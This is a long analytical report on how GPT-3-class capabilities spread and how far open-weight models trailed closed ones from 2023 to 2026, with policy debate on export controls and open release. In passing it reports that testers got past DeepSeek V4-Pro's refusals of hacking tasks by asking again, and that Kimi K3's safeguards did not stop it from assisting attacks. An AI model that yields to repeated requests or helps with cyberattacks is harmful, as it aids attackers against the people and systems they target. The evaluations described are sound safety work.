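The clearest test of Cottier's ranking is EleutherAI, the only group besides Meta that Cottier knew to have openly set out to replicate GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, confirm that this was the group's initial goal in July 2020. On an early project page, EleutherAI said that its code should work for models of GPT-3's size, and that its volunteers had run a 200-billion-parameter model for a single training step. This tested the software but not whether the group could afford a full training run, which took more than 90,000 steps for GPT-3.

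VentureBeat reported that the cloud company CoreWeave then offered EleutherAI its hardware in exchange for an open GPT-3-like model that CoreWeave's customers could use. The result was GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier concluded that a shortage of processors had kept EleutherAI from going further. Sid Black, who did most of the work on the model, said the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 with more processors, but later estimated only a 40% to 50% chance that it had the necessary skill.

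A member of EleutherAI replied to Cottier's study that the group had chosen not to go beyond 20 billion parameters. This can be reconciled with Cottier's account, because a shortage of compute made the choice easy. GPT-NeoX-20B trained for 76 days on 96 A100s. At the same speed, those processors would have taken about 420 days to perform GPT-3's training computation. EleutherAI could train a much smaller model, run the processors for 14 months, or look for another sponsor.

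EleutherAI wrote in a retrospective that its "biggest blocker" was that most contributors could not keep up advanced research alongside a 40-hour job. Another EleutherAI account, by Phang and colleagues, also describes volunteers who lost interest or delivered their work late. Cottier's comparison of computing bills with salaries can't capture this problem, because volunteers are unpaid.

The group also had less reason to continue once others released large models. According to the retrospective, it had trained models because researchers needed direct access to something like GPT-3, and it could now study the models others had released. OPT-175B came out three months after GPT-NeoX-20B, which helps explain why the group didn't train a larger model, though it came too late to explain the original choice of 20 billion parameters.

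Cottier overstates how close EleutherAI came to GPT-3 in training compute. Cottier puts GPT-NeoX-20B's at 9.3 × 10²² FLOP and mistakenly calls this roughly three times GPT-3's, when it is about a third. The token count that Black and colleagues published implies a lower figure of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-3's.

The difference affects Cottier's conclusion that a group like EleutherAI could match GPT-3 by the end of 2022 if it collected enough text. Cottier reasoned that DeepMind's formula reduced the necessary compute to 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, hardly more than 9.3 × 10²². With the corrected formula, the project would have needed 1.92 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times what EleutherAI had actually used.

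### How the forecasts turned out

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants suggested developers of such models might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. The participants wanted the leading developers to use that time to set norms for everyone else.

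DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after OpenAI's paper, which fits the forecast if it is counted from the paper. If it is counted from the meeting, the forecast fits Jurassic-1, assuming AI21 did finish training in June 2021. But if "reproduce" means building an actual replica, the forecast was much too short. The participants were right about how fast the strongest competitors could move, but they expected the rest to catch up sooner than they did. There was also less time to set norms than anyone outside DeepMind could tell, because DeepMind started training Gopher the month after the meeting and said nothing about it publicly for a year.

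Cottier predicted, with 70% confidence, that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models than in the previous three years. ChatGPT was already out when Cottier made the final edits, so the commercial reasons for secrecy were becoming obvious. The prediction came true within months, when OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and Google withheld PaLM 2's. The trend went beyond those three companies. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had identified 81 models with confirmed training compute above 10²³ FLOP, and another 86 that might exceed it but whose developers had disclosed too little to confirm it.

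Cottier's forecast of how many more developers would build GPT-3-like models is harder to evaluate. About ten had built one by August 2022. Cottier reasoned that DeepMind's scaling results had cut the cost to a third, and that ten times as many organisations could then afford it, because small budgets are far more common than large ones. That gave about 100 more developers by August 2024 if skill were no barrier, and 20 if it were. With the corrected saving of 1.6 times, the same rule of thumb would have given about 27 if skill were no barrier, and 5 if it were.

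Epoch AI's data come closest to an answer, though they count models, not developers, and include mixture-of-experts and image models. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists 32 models known to exceed 10²³ FLOP by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, plus 94 unconfirmed ones. (Epoch's figures for 2020 conflict, with 2, 5 and 11 models in different places, so the later counts are a safer basis.)

If half of the 95 additional confirmed models came from newcomers, and each newcomer built two, there would be about 24 new developers. The true proportions are unknown, but the newcomers include TII, MosaicML, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Baichuan. Rahman and colleagues also list one model each from Germany, Japan and Finland, which had no developers in Cottier's survey. Cottier's figure of 20 therefore looks about right, or somewhat low once the unconfirmed models are included. A hundred looks too high,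 because more than half of the roughly 190 added or unconfirmed models would each have to come from a different newcomer, and Google, Meta and other established developers released many of them.

Training at GPT-3's scale has since become ordinary. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30 times GPT-3's compute. The largest run in its records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

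## The gap between closed and open models from 2023 to 2026

By the time Meta released Llama 2, many developers could train a model like GPT-3. Researchers turned to asking how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Estimates since 2023 range from no gap to 22 months, mostly because people have measured different things.

### Measuring a lag

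The usual method starts with an open model's score on some test and looks back for the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well:

lag = release date of the open weights − first date on which a closed model reached the same score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how far open models lag behind closed ones, using the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. The strongest open model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level around 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no open model had beaten Kimi.

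Moonshot was 64 days behind when it published, and a month later the best open model was 93 days behind. An average lag over releases will therefore be lower than an average over days, even with the same models and the same test.

Other releases lagged by roughly two to six months, by Raschka's count. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026.

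A time lag doesn't measure how large the remaining difference is. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody can know how long open models will take to reach that score. yaroslavvb (2026) gives a similar warning in *How far behind is open-source AI?* about GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026. It scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time already scored 60.

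### From training compute to a capabilities index

The earliest estimate, from Almazrouei and colleagues in November 2023, compared the pretraining compute of open and closed models over time, rather than their test scores. It put open models about 18 months behind, with no sign that the gap was widening. Few open models had used more than 10,000 petaFLOP/s-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), which is about what Meta used to train Llama 2 70B. A lag in compute probably overstates the lag in ability, because later developers get more ability from the same compute, as Meta did with the 13B LLaMA.

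Ben Cottier, who had studied the diffusion of GPT-3, later led a 2024 Epoch AI report on open models. According to TIME, its main finding was that open models lagged closed ones by about one year on average. *Beyond the Binary* gives the report's range as 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. One of its examples was Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

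Raschka gives the same model a lag of 71 days. The 16 months run from GPT-4's release to the release of the first open model that equalled it. The 71 days run back from Llama's release to the release of the first closed model with Llama's score, which falls on the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Both figures can be right if Llama was better than the original GPT-4.

Epoch AI's later estimates use its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, so models can be compared even if they weren't all tested on the same ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

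In October 2025, Epoch AI measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each level of the index. The average since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch counted statistically insignificant differences as ties, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, counted as catching up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. The gap varied widely. Llama 3.1 405B closed it on release by tying with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and it reopened when OpenAI launched o1-mini in September 2024.

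Epoch AI used a different procedure for its May 2026 estimate, which put the average gap at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was no better. To allow for statistical error, Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open model as equal if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

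This rule is lenient toward open models. If they had to score higher outright, the average gap would be six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released 153 days earlier. Kimi had therefore not caught up with Gemini under the stricter rule, but it would count as having done so under the looser one if it led in one sample out of twenty.

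The gap in points also suggests a lag of more than four months. Open models were 8 points behind on average (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a pace at which gaining 8 points takes about seven months. Six months is therefore the safer estimate for the first half of 2026. The change from three months to four is not good evidence that open models fell further behind, because the method changed and the earlier interval extends past five months.

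### One model, six comparisons

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June 2026. Its developer is Z.ai, the Chinese company that worked on GLM-130B in 2022 under the name Zhipu.AI. Within weeks, several organisations compared it with closed models and reached different estimates of how far it lagged behind.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking skills in two ways, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed its overall and cyber abilities. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy SemiAnalysis tested it on agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks such as programming or research by itself.

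| Source | What the tests cover | Closed model at about the same level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agentic work | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
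| AISI | Simulated attacks on networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

The lags for CAISI's comparisons are calculated from release dates. The longest lag is twice the shortest, even though both are for the same model, tested at about the same time. A headline figure of "four months" or "six months" therefore needs the name of the test beside it.

### Cyber skills

AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a weakness in a program or working out how a piece of software operates. The 70 tasks range from exercises for people with no security experience to problems for experts, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty.

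The simulated attacks require a model to plan and carry out many steps in order. The best documented is a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

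AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. The true lag could be slightly shorter because AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance.

An estimate for three months later is a little worse for open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts them 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber skills in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. The estimate uses a cyber version of the ECI, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack.

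The two organisations use different tests, but timing may also explain part of the difference. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's cyber index. AISI had matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from before that jump, and it warned that its result did not predict whether open models would make a similar one. The lag behind Mythos Preview grows until an open model matches it.

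### Public and private tests

In spring 2026, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and about 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Anyone can download the questions of a public benchmark, so a developer can train on them by accident or on purpose. The owners of a private benchmark keep the questions secret.

To get these figures, analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and noted when the first closed and the first open model passed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later. The analysts compared about 110 such pairs. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

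Secrecy may not explain the whole difference. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the private group may contain the subjects where open models are weakest. Testers also tend to run open models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and those companies' errors can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which could have made closed models look better than they were.

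A test that is new to everyone avoids some of these problems. In September 2026 Epoch AI published results from a benchmark in which models interpret photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Open models were about seven months behind closed ones, a longer gap than most estimates from public tests and a shorter one than those from private tests.

### Why the measures disagree

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark without seeing its answers by building many practice tasks that closely resemble it. Cloutier and colleagues kept using Claude Fable 5 for their own work even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the benchmarks they had chosen. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks. Developers of closed models also tune to benchmarks. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, contrasts the "incredible benchmarks"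 of Google's Gemini 3 with how little people used it for agentic work. Tuning makes the gap look smaller than it is only if developers of open models do more of it. Epoch AI considers this plausible because open models do worse on private tests.

Distillation also shortens the lag, because competitors can train on a closed model's answers, as Stanford's researchers did for Alpaca. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did, which distillation helps them do faster. But Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that imitation helped mainly on the kinds of questions the imitating model had been trained on. If that still holds, distillation would bring open models close on common tasks and leave them further behind on unusual ones. Outsiders can't check this directly, because they rarely know what data a company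 used for training.

All these lags start when the public could first use the closed model, which may be long after its developer had it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days, so counted from mid-February it was 289 days behind, or more than nine months. Open developers also need time between training and release, so the fair correction is less than 114 days, but probably not zero.

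Epoch AI can only rate models with enough published scores, and companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so the strongest closed models may be missing from the comparison. The published lags therefore reflect the models customers can use, and the gap between the best models the laboratories have built is probably larger.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap has narrowed quickly. They divide the period into three eras, each with its own benchmarks because old tests become too easy, and measure how long open models took to pass the first important closed model of each era. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, an updated DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after 8.5 months. Among agentic models, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. By their account, the time has halved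 with each era.

Three eras are a very small sample, and the result depends on which model the gap is measured from. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same agentic tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Measuring from GPT-5.2 instead would turn the last halving into a reduction of less than a third. The result depends just as much on the choice of tests. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, but Llama 2 had come within about a point of GPT-3.5 on MMLU and school mathematics a year earlier.

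Interconnects, whose author strongly supports open models, reports a gap of about six months that is "holding steady". AISI's cyber tests show a narrower gap than in 2025, while the thresholds on public and private benchmarks show a wider one than in January 2025. The evidence supports a large reduction in the gap between 2023 and the start of 2025, and no clear direction afterwards. Even a steady gap surprised many experts, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have far more computing power and data.

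Most of the leading developers of open models are Chinese, so the gap between Chinese and American models overlaps with the gap between open and closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or not, had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

### Why GPT-3's 23 months do not belong in this series

The 23 months between GPT-3's paper and Meta's OPT-175B are not comparable with a later lag of four months, so the two figures do not show that diffusion became six times faster. The 23 months are the time taken to replicate GPT-3, while the later lags are the time taken to match a closed model's scores with a model of any design, size or training method. Judged by its score on a test of factual knowledge, OPT-175B would not have counted as having caught up with GPT-3.

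The index doesn't resolve the question either. Epoch AI has extended the ECI back to December 2021, but warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, and GPT-3 came out before the period the index covers.

A fairer comparison measures the time from a closed model's appearance to the first widely available weights that equalled it. This took 33 months for GPT-3, until the 13B LLaMA leaked, and about 16 months for GPT-4. The two figures also rely on different tests, but they measure the same kind of event.

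### Frontier performance on a gaming computer

Few people have the hardware to run the largest open models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the performance of the best models becomes available on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 after 6 to 12 months.

Memory sets the limit. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 29.8 gibibytes. Epoch reserved 6.6 for the keys and values of a text of about 8,000 tokens and 2 for other software, and assumed that 4-bit rounding reduces each parameter to 0.54 bytes on average:

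(29.8 − 6.6 − 2) × 2³⁰ / 0.54 ≈ 42 billion parameters

Epoch rounded this down to 40 billion. It then fitted one trend line to the best models below the limit and another to the best models of any size, and measured the average distance between them:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
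| LM Arena (people vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, is a typical example of the gap between closed and open models. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, one percentage point less than OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier.

The longest lag is on the one measure that uses people's votes instead of questions with fixed answers. This fits Epoch's warning that developers of small models are especially likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than 6 to 12 months. The memory estimate is also optimistic for reasoning models, which can write 20,000 tokens before they finish. The keys and values for that many tokens would take about 15 gibibytes, leaving room for only about 25 billion parameters, so EXAONE would no longer fit.

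*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared open models with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest open model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 82.3% on MMLU-Pro, against 87.4% for the best closed model. Open models small enough to run locally were 11% to 13% less accurate than the closed ones.

For many users, price matters more than the top score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) plotted models' error rates on GPQA Diamond against the cost of running the test. Open models gave the best results for the money at low and medium prices, while most of the models at the most accurate end were closed.

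## What the spread of models implies for who can build and restrict them

Anyone with enough hardware can now run a model that is a few months behind the best closed ones, but few organisations can train such a model. Researchers disagree about how long this will last, and about whether governments and companies should try to slow the spread or are still able to.

### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

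Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the money a developer spends on training. Hardware turns the money into computing operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

performance = f_algorithms(f_hardware(investment))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, which helps the richest developers as much as anyone.

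As an example, suppose that a new ability costs $10 million to train today. Hardware gets 1.4 times as efficient each year and algorithms 2.8 times, the rates that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025). Together they make each dollar go 3.92 times as far every year. Three developers with constant budgets would then fare as follows:

| Developer | Budget | Can train the ability after | Value of the budget in year 5, at today's efficiency |
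|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $10 million | 0 years | $9.3 billion |
| Start-up | $1 million | 1.7 years | $930 million |
| Individual | $10,000 | 5.1 years | $9.3 million |

The ability reaches everyone, but the large company can always train with a thousand times as much compute as the individual. In practice, leading companies also increase their budgets. If the large company multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, the start-up's lag grows by almost six months a year and reaches 3.3 years after five years.

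Both effects are visible in early 2023. Meta's 13B LLaMA scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on MMLU. Training it would have cost about $290,000, assuming a price of $2 per processor-hour and the processor speed Meta reported for its largest LLaMA. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million. The cost therefore fell fortyfold in 33 months, or nearly fourfold a year, though the uncertainty in Cottier's estimate allows anything from 2.8-fold to 5.6-fold a year. Less than three weeks after LLaMA, OpenAI released GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 67 times as much compute to train as GPT-3.

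The lag between closed and open models has not grown as it did in the example. One reason is that the companies behind the best open models have also increased their budgets. Another is that the simple version of the theory assumes developers can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in their paper and note that a leader who releases weights removes the cost barrier for everyone else. Most people who have a copy of a model as good as GPT-3 got it through such a release.

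### Whether small developers catch up

Gundlach and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "meek" models trained on small budgets will eventually come close to the best. They rely on diminishing returns. Using one version of DeepMind's scaling law, they relate the loss of a well-balanced model to its compute C:

L = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^−0.155

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the loss above 1.7, so the same factor buys a smaller absolute gain each time. The team compares a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. Their formula gives:

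| Year | Leader's budget | Small developer's budget | Leader's advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | $1,000 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,500 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | $1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The advantage peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's spending keeps growing exponentially.

A small difference in loss can still matter a great deal. Gopher far outscored GPT-3 on MMLU with almost the same predicted loss, though better training text probably explains part of that. Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence in real models. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use were quickly catching up with the best on MMLU-Pro, but the data for small training budgets were inconclusive, and the gap there may even have been growing. The theory also assumes that every developer trains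 models to predict the same human text. Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from text that other models wrote.

Three of the same researchers helped write a reply in July 2026. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the answer depends on how one measures performance. They call a measure P "meek" if the gap between two developers disappears in the long run, even when one developer's compute grows exponentially faster:

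P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0, for any b > a > 1

A measure that is not meek is "mighty." Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which is very slow.

The same pair of models can therefore converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a model fails if it gets any step wrong. With an error rate of ε per step, it completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. Here are two developers at two dates, with invented error rates:

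| | Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer, now | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Leader, now | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Small developer, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Leader, later | 0.001% | 99.99% | 69,314 steps |

On the short task, the gap shrinks from almost 9 points to 1. But the longest task the leader can manage goes from 10 times as long as the other model's to 100 times as long. A customer who needs short pieces of code would soon stop caring which model to use, but one who wants to hand over a month's work would keep paying for the better model. Chess is a real example, since the best programs keep improving but any cheap phone can already beat the world champion.

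The best models have become hard to tell apart on MMLU, a test with a maximum score. AISI's cyber tests showed a longer lag on long simulated attacks than on short tasks. Neither result proves that a developer with $1,000 will catch up, because the companies behind the leading open models have far more money than that, though less than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

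If most of the harm comes once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen, further improvement adds little to the harm, and small developers will eventually reach the same point. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limiting a rival's compute only delays such an ability. The limits could preserve a lasting lead where more performance always helps, or where the reward goes to whoever is ahead.

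### Proposals to limit the spread

Ben Cottier's 2022 study of GPT-3 for Rethink Priorities ended with proposals for slowing diffusion. Cottier was concerned about much more powerful future systems, and wanted them to arrive later and from fewer developers. The proposals cover the three things a developer needs:

- **Compute.** Cottier thought this deserved the most effort, because developers would go on needing more of it and it seemed the easiest of the three to control. Others had already studied how to do so, so Cottier left out the details.
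- **Data.** Developers should stop publishing large new datasets. Owners could instead let customers train models on the data without giving them a copy.
- **Insights.** Leading laboratories should discuss the risks of publishing key methods, and spend more on security. Cottier guessed that there was a 20% chance (range 1–50%) that such talks would lead them to publish one fewer insight a year as important as DeepMind's scaling laws.

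Cottier also advised acting when developers build models rather than when people use them, because using a model is much cheaper than building one. Cottier estimated that the compute for the largest practical use of a GPT-3-like model would cost $2.6 million, about 20% of the cost of developing one. Generating 150 million words with BLOOM would take a day and cost $240 on rented machines, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. Someone could produce as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year with $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in wages.

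This advice depended on training being expensive and developers keeping the weights private, conditions that Cottier said make diffusion much easier to limit. The second condition soon failed. LLaMA leaked within months, and by July 2023 companies could download Falcon-40B and Llama 2 for free. Anyone who wanted to misuse a model could now skip the expense of training and only had to run it, which Cottier's figures show costs little. Running a model has since become even cheaper for some tasks. When AISI ran simulated attacks on a company network in 2026, it estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

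Developers largely ignored the advice on data, and in 2023 both Together and TII published large collections of training text. The leading laboratories did become more secretive about their methods, but competitors still worked out many of them. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and speculates that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1.

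Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this cuts the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. It may not take much text, since one team distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A company that keeps its methods secret can't prevent distillation this way as long as it sells access to the model.

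Cottier's argument about compute has held up best. Epoch AI expected in April 2026 that export controls on chips would keep Chinese laboratories from narrowing the gap much over the next two to three years. Still, companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute have stayed within months of them, so chip restrictions delay rivals less than the difference in spending suggests. They also have no effect on models that people have already downloaded. Cottier was right that development is the better stage at which to intervene, but the crucial moment is now the decision to release the weights, because until then one company controls every copy.

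### Marginal risk and the case for open release

Supporters of open release object that critics often measure its risks against a world without language models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring marginal risk instead, which is the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. If a search engine already gives a criminal the same help, withholding a model prevents little harm. The paper's 25 authors include people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all publish or host open models.

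*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a report on a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of their method:

1. Say exactly who might do what with the model.
2. Work out how great the risk is without open models.
3. Check what defences already exist.
4. Find evidence of how much the release would add to the risk.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
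6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams. Most of it didn't establish the marginal risk, often because it skipped some of the steps needed to assess it. This gap in the evidence doesn't show that the risk was low.

They also describe the benefits of open models. A hospital or bank can run one without sending confidential data to another company. Users can decide for themselves what the model should refuse, researchers can repeat experiments, and customers depend less on a few suppliers. Some of these benefits have limits. For example, researchers also need the training data to find out where a model's biases come from. The advantage for repeating experiments was confirmed later, when OpenAI shut down GPT-3 and researchers could no longer rerun their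 experiments on it.

When strong open models already exist, the method can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. A company that releases a model no better than one already online adds almost nothing to the risk. The next company can release a slightly better one and claim nearly the same. Assessors should therefore also compare the model with what was available a year or two earlier, and check whether defences have kept up.

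In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, supported open release. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government not restrict the weights of existing models, but collect and evaluate evidence of risks and act if necessary. It wanted to keep the option of restricting "certain classes of model weights in the future". The agency acknowledged that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future models. It also wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

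Waiting for evidence of harm before restricting open weights was reasonable for the models of 2024, given how little evidence there was. But this policy works badly if nobody can undo a release. A company that finds its closed model too dangerous can add filters, ban users or switch it off. With open weights, a regulator who finds evidence of harm can act only on the next model. Because a developer can release weights later but can't take them back, uncertainty about the danger is a reason to test first and accept some delay in the benefits.

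Safeguards built into an open model offer little protection, because users can remove them by further training. Kapoor and colleagues point out that customers can sometimes do the same to a closed model if its developer offers fine-tuning, but the developer can still cut off their access. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

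By 2026 there was better evidence on cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues had thought the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws was low. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 did better than any earlier open model at offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. These results cover the fourth step of the method better than the older studies did. They don't show how often criminals use such models, or how well the models would do against active defenders, which AISI's simulated networks lack.

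### What a few months are worth

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a leading company's discovery of an ability and its spread to others a "critical period". They want leading companies to warn governments during this time and use their stronger models for defence. AISI likewise describes its estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills as preparation time.

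Whether that is enough depends on the threat. A software company can use the best closed model to look for flaws in its own products and release fixes within a few months, though many customers will be slow to install them. For a pandemic, the critical period is far too short. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Governments are also slow. The NTIA published its report nine months after the president ordered it, longer than most of the lags measured in 2026.

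The period also helps only defenders who can use the closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The Next Web called it the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic objected that other models, such as GPT-5.5, had the same ability, and about 100 cybersecurity leaders called for the order's reversal. The episode shows that a government can cut off all access to a closed model, and that doing so can take it away from defenders as well as attackers. No order could have had the same effect on GLM-5.2, because people could run it on their own machines.

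### The dispute over Chinese open models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off a new debate over open models in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American ones. Technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix more problems in an open model.

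Amodei answered for Anthropic three days later. He opposed a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, arguing that law-abiding American businesses are not the people likely to misuse them. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted tests to settle the question.

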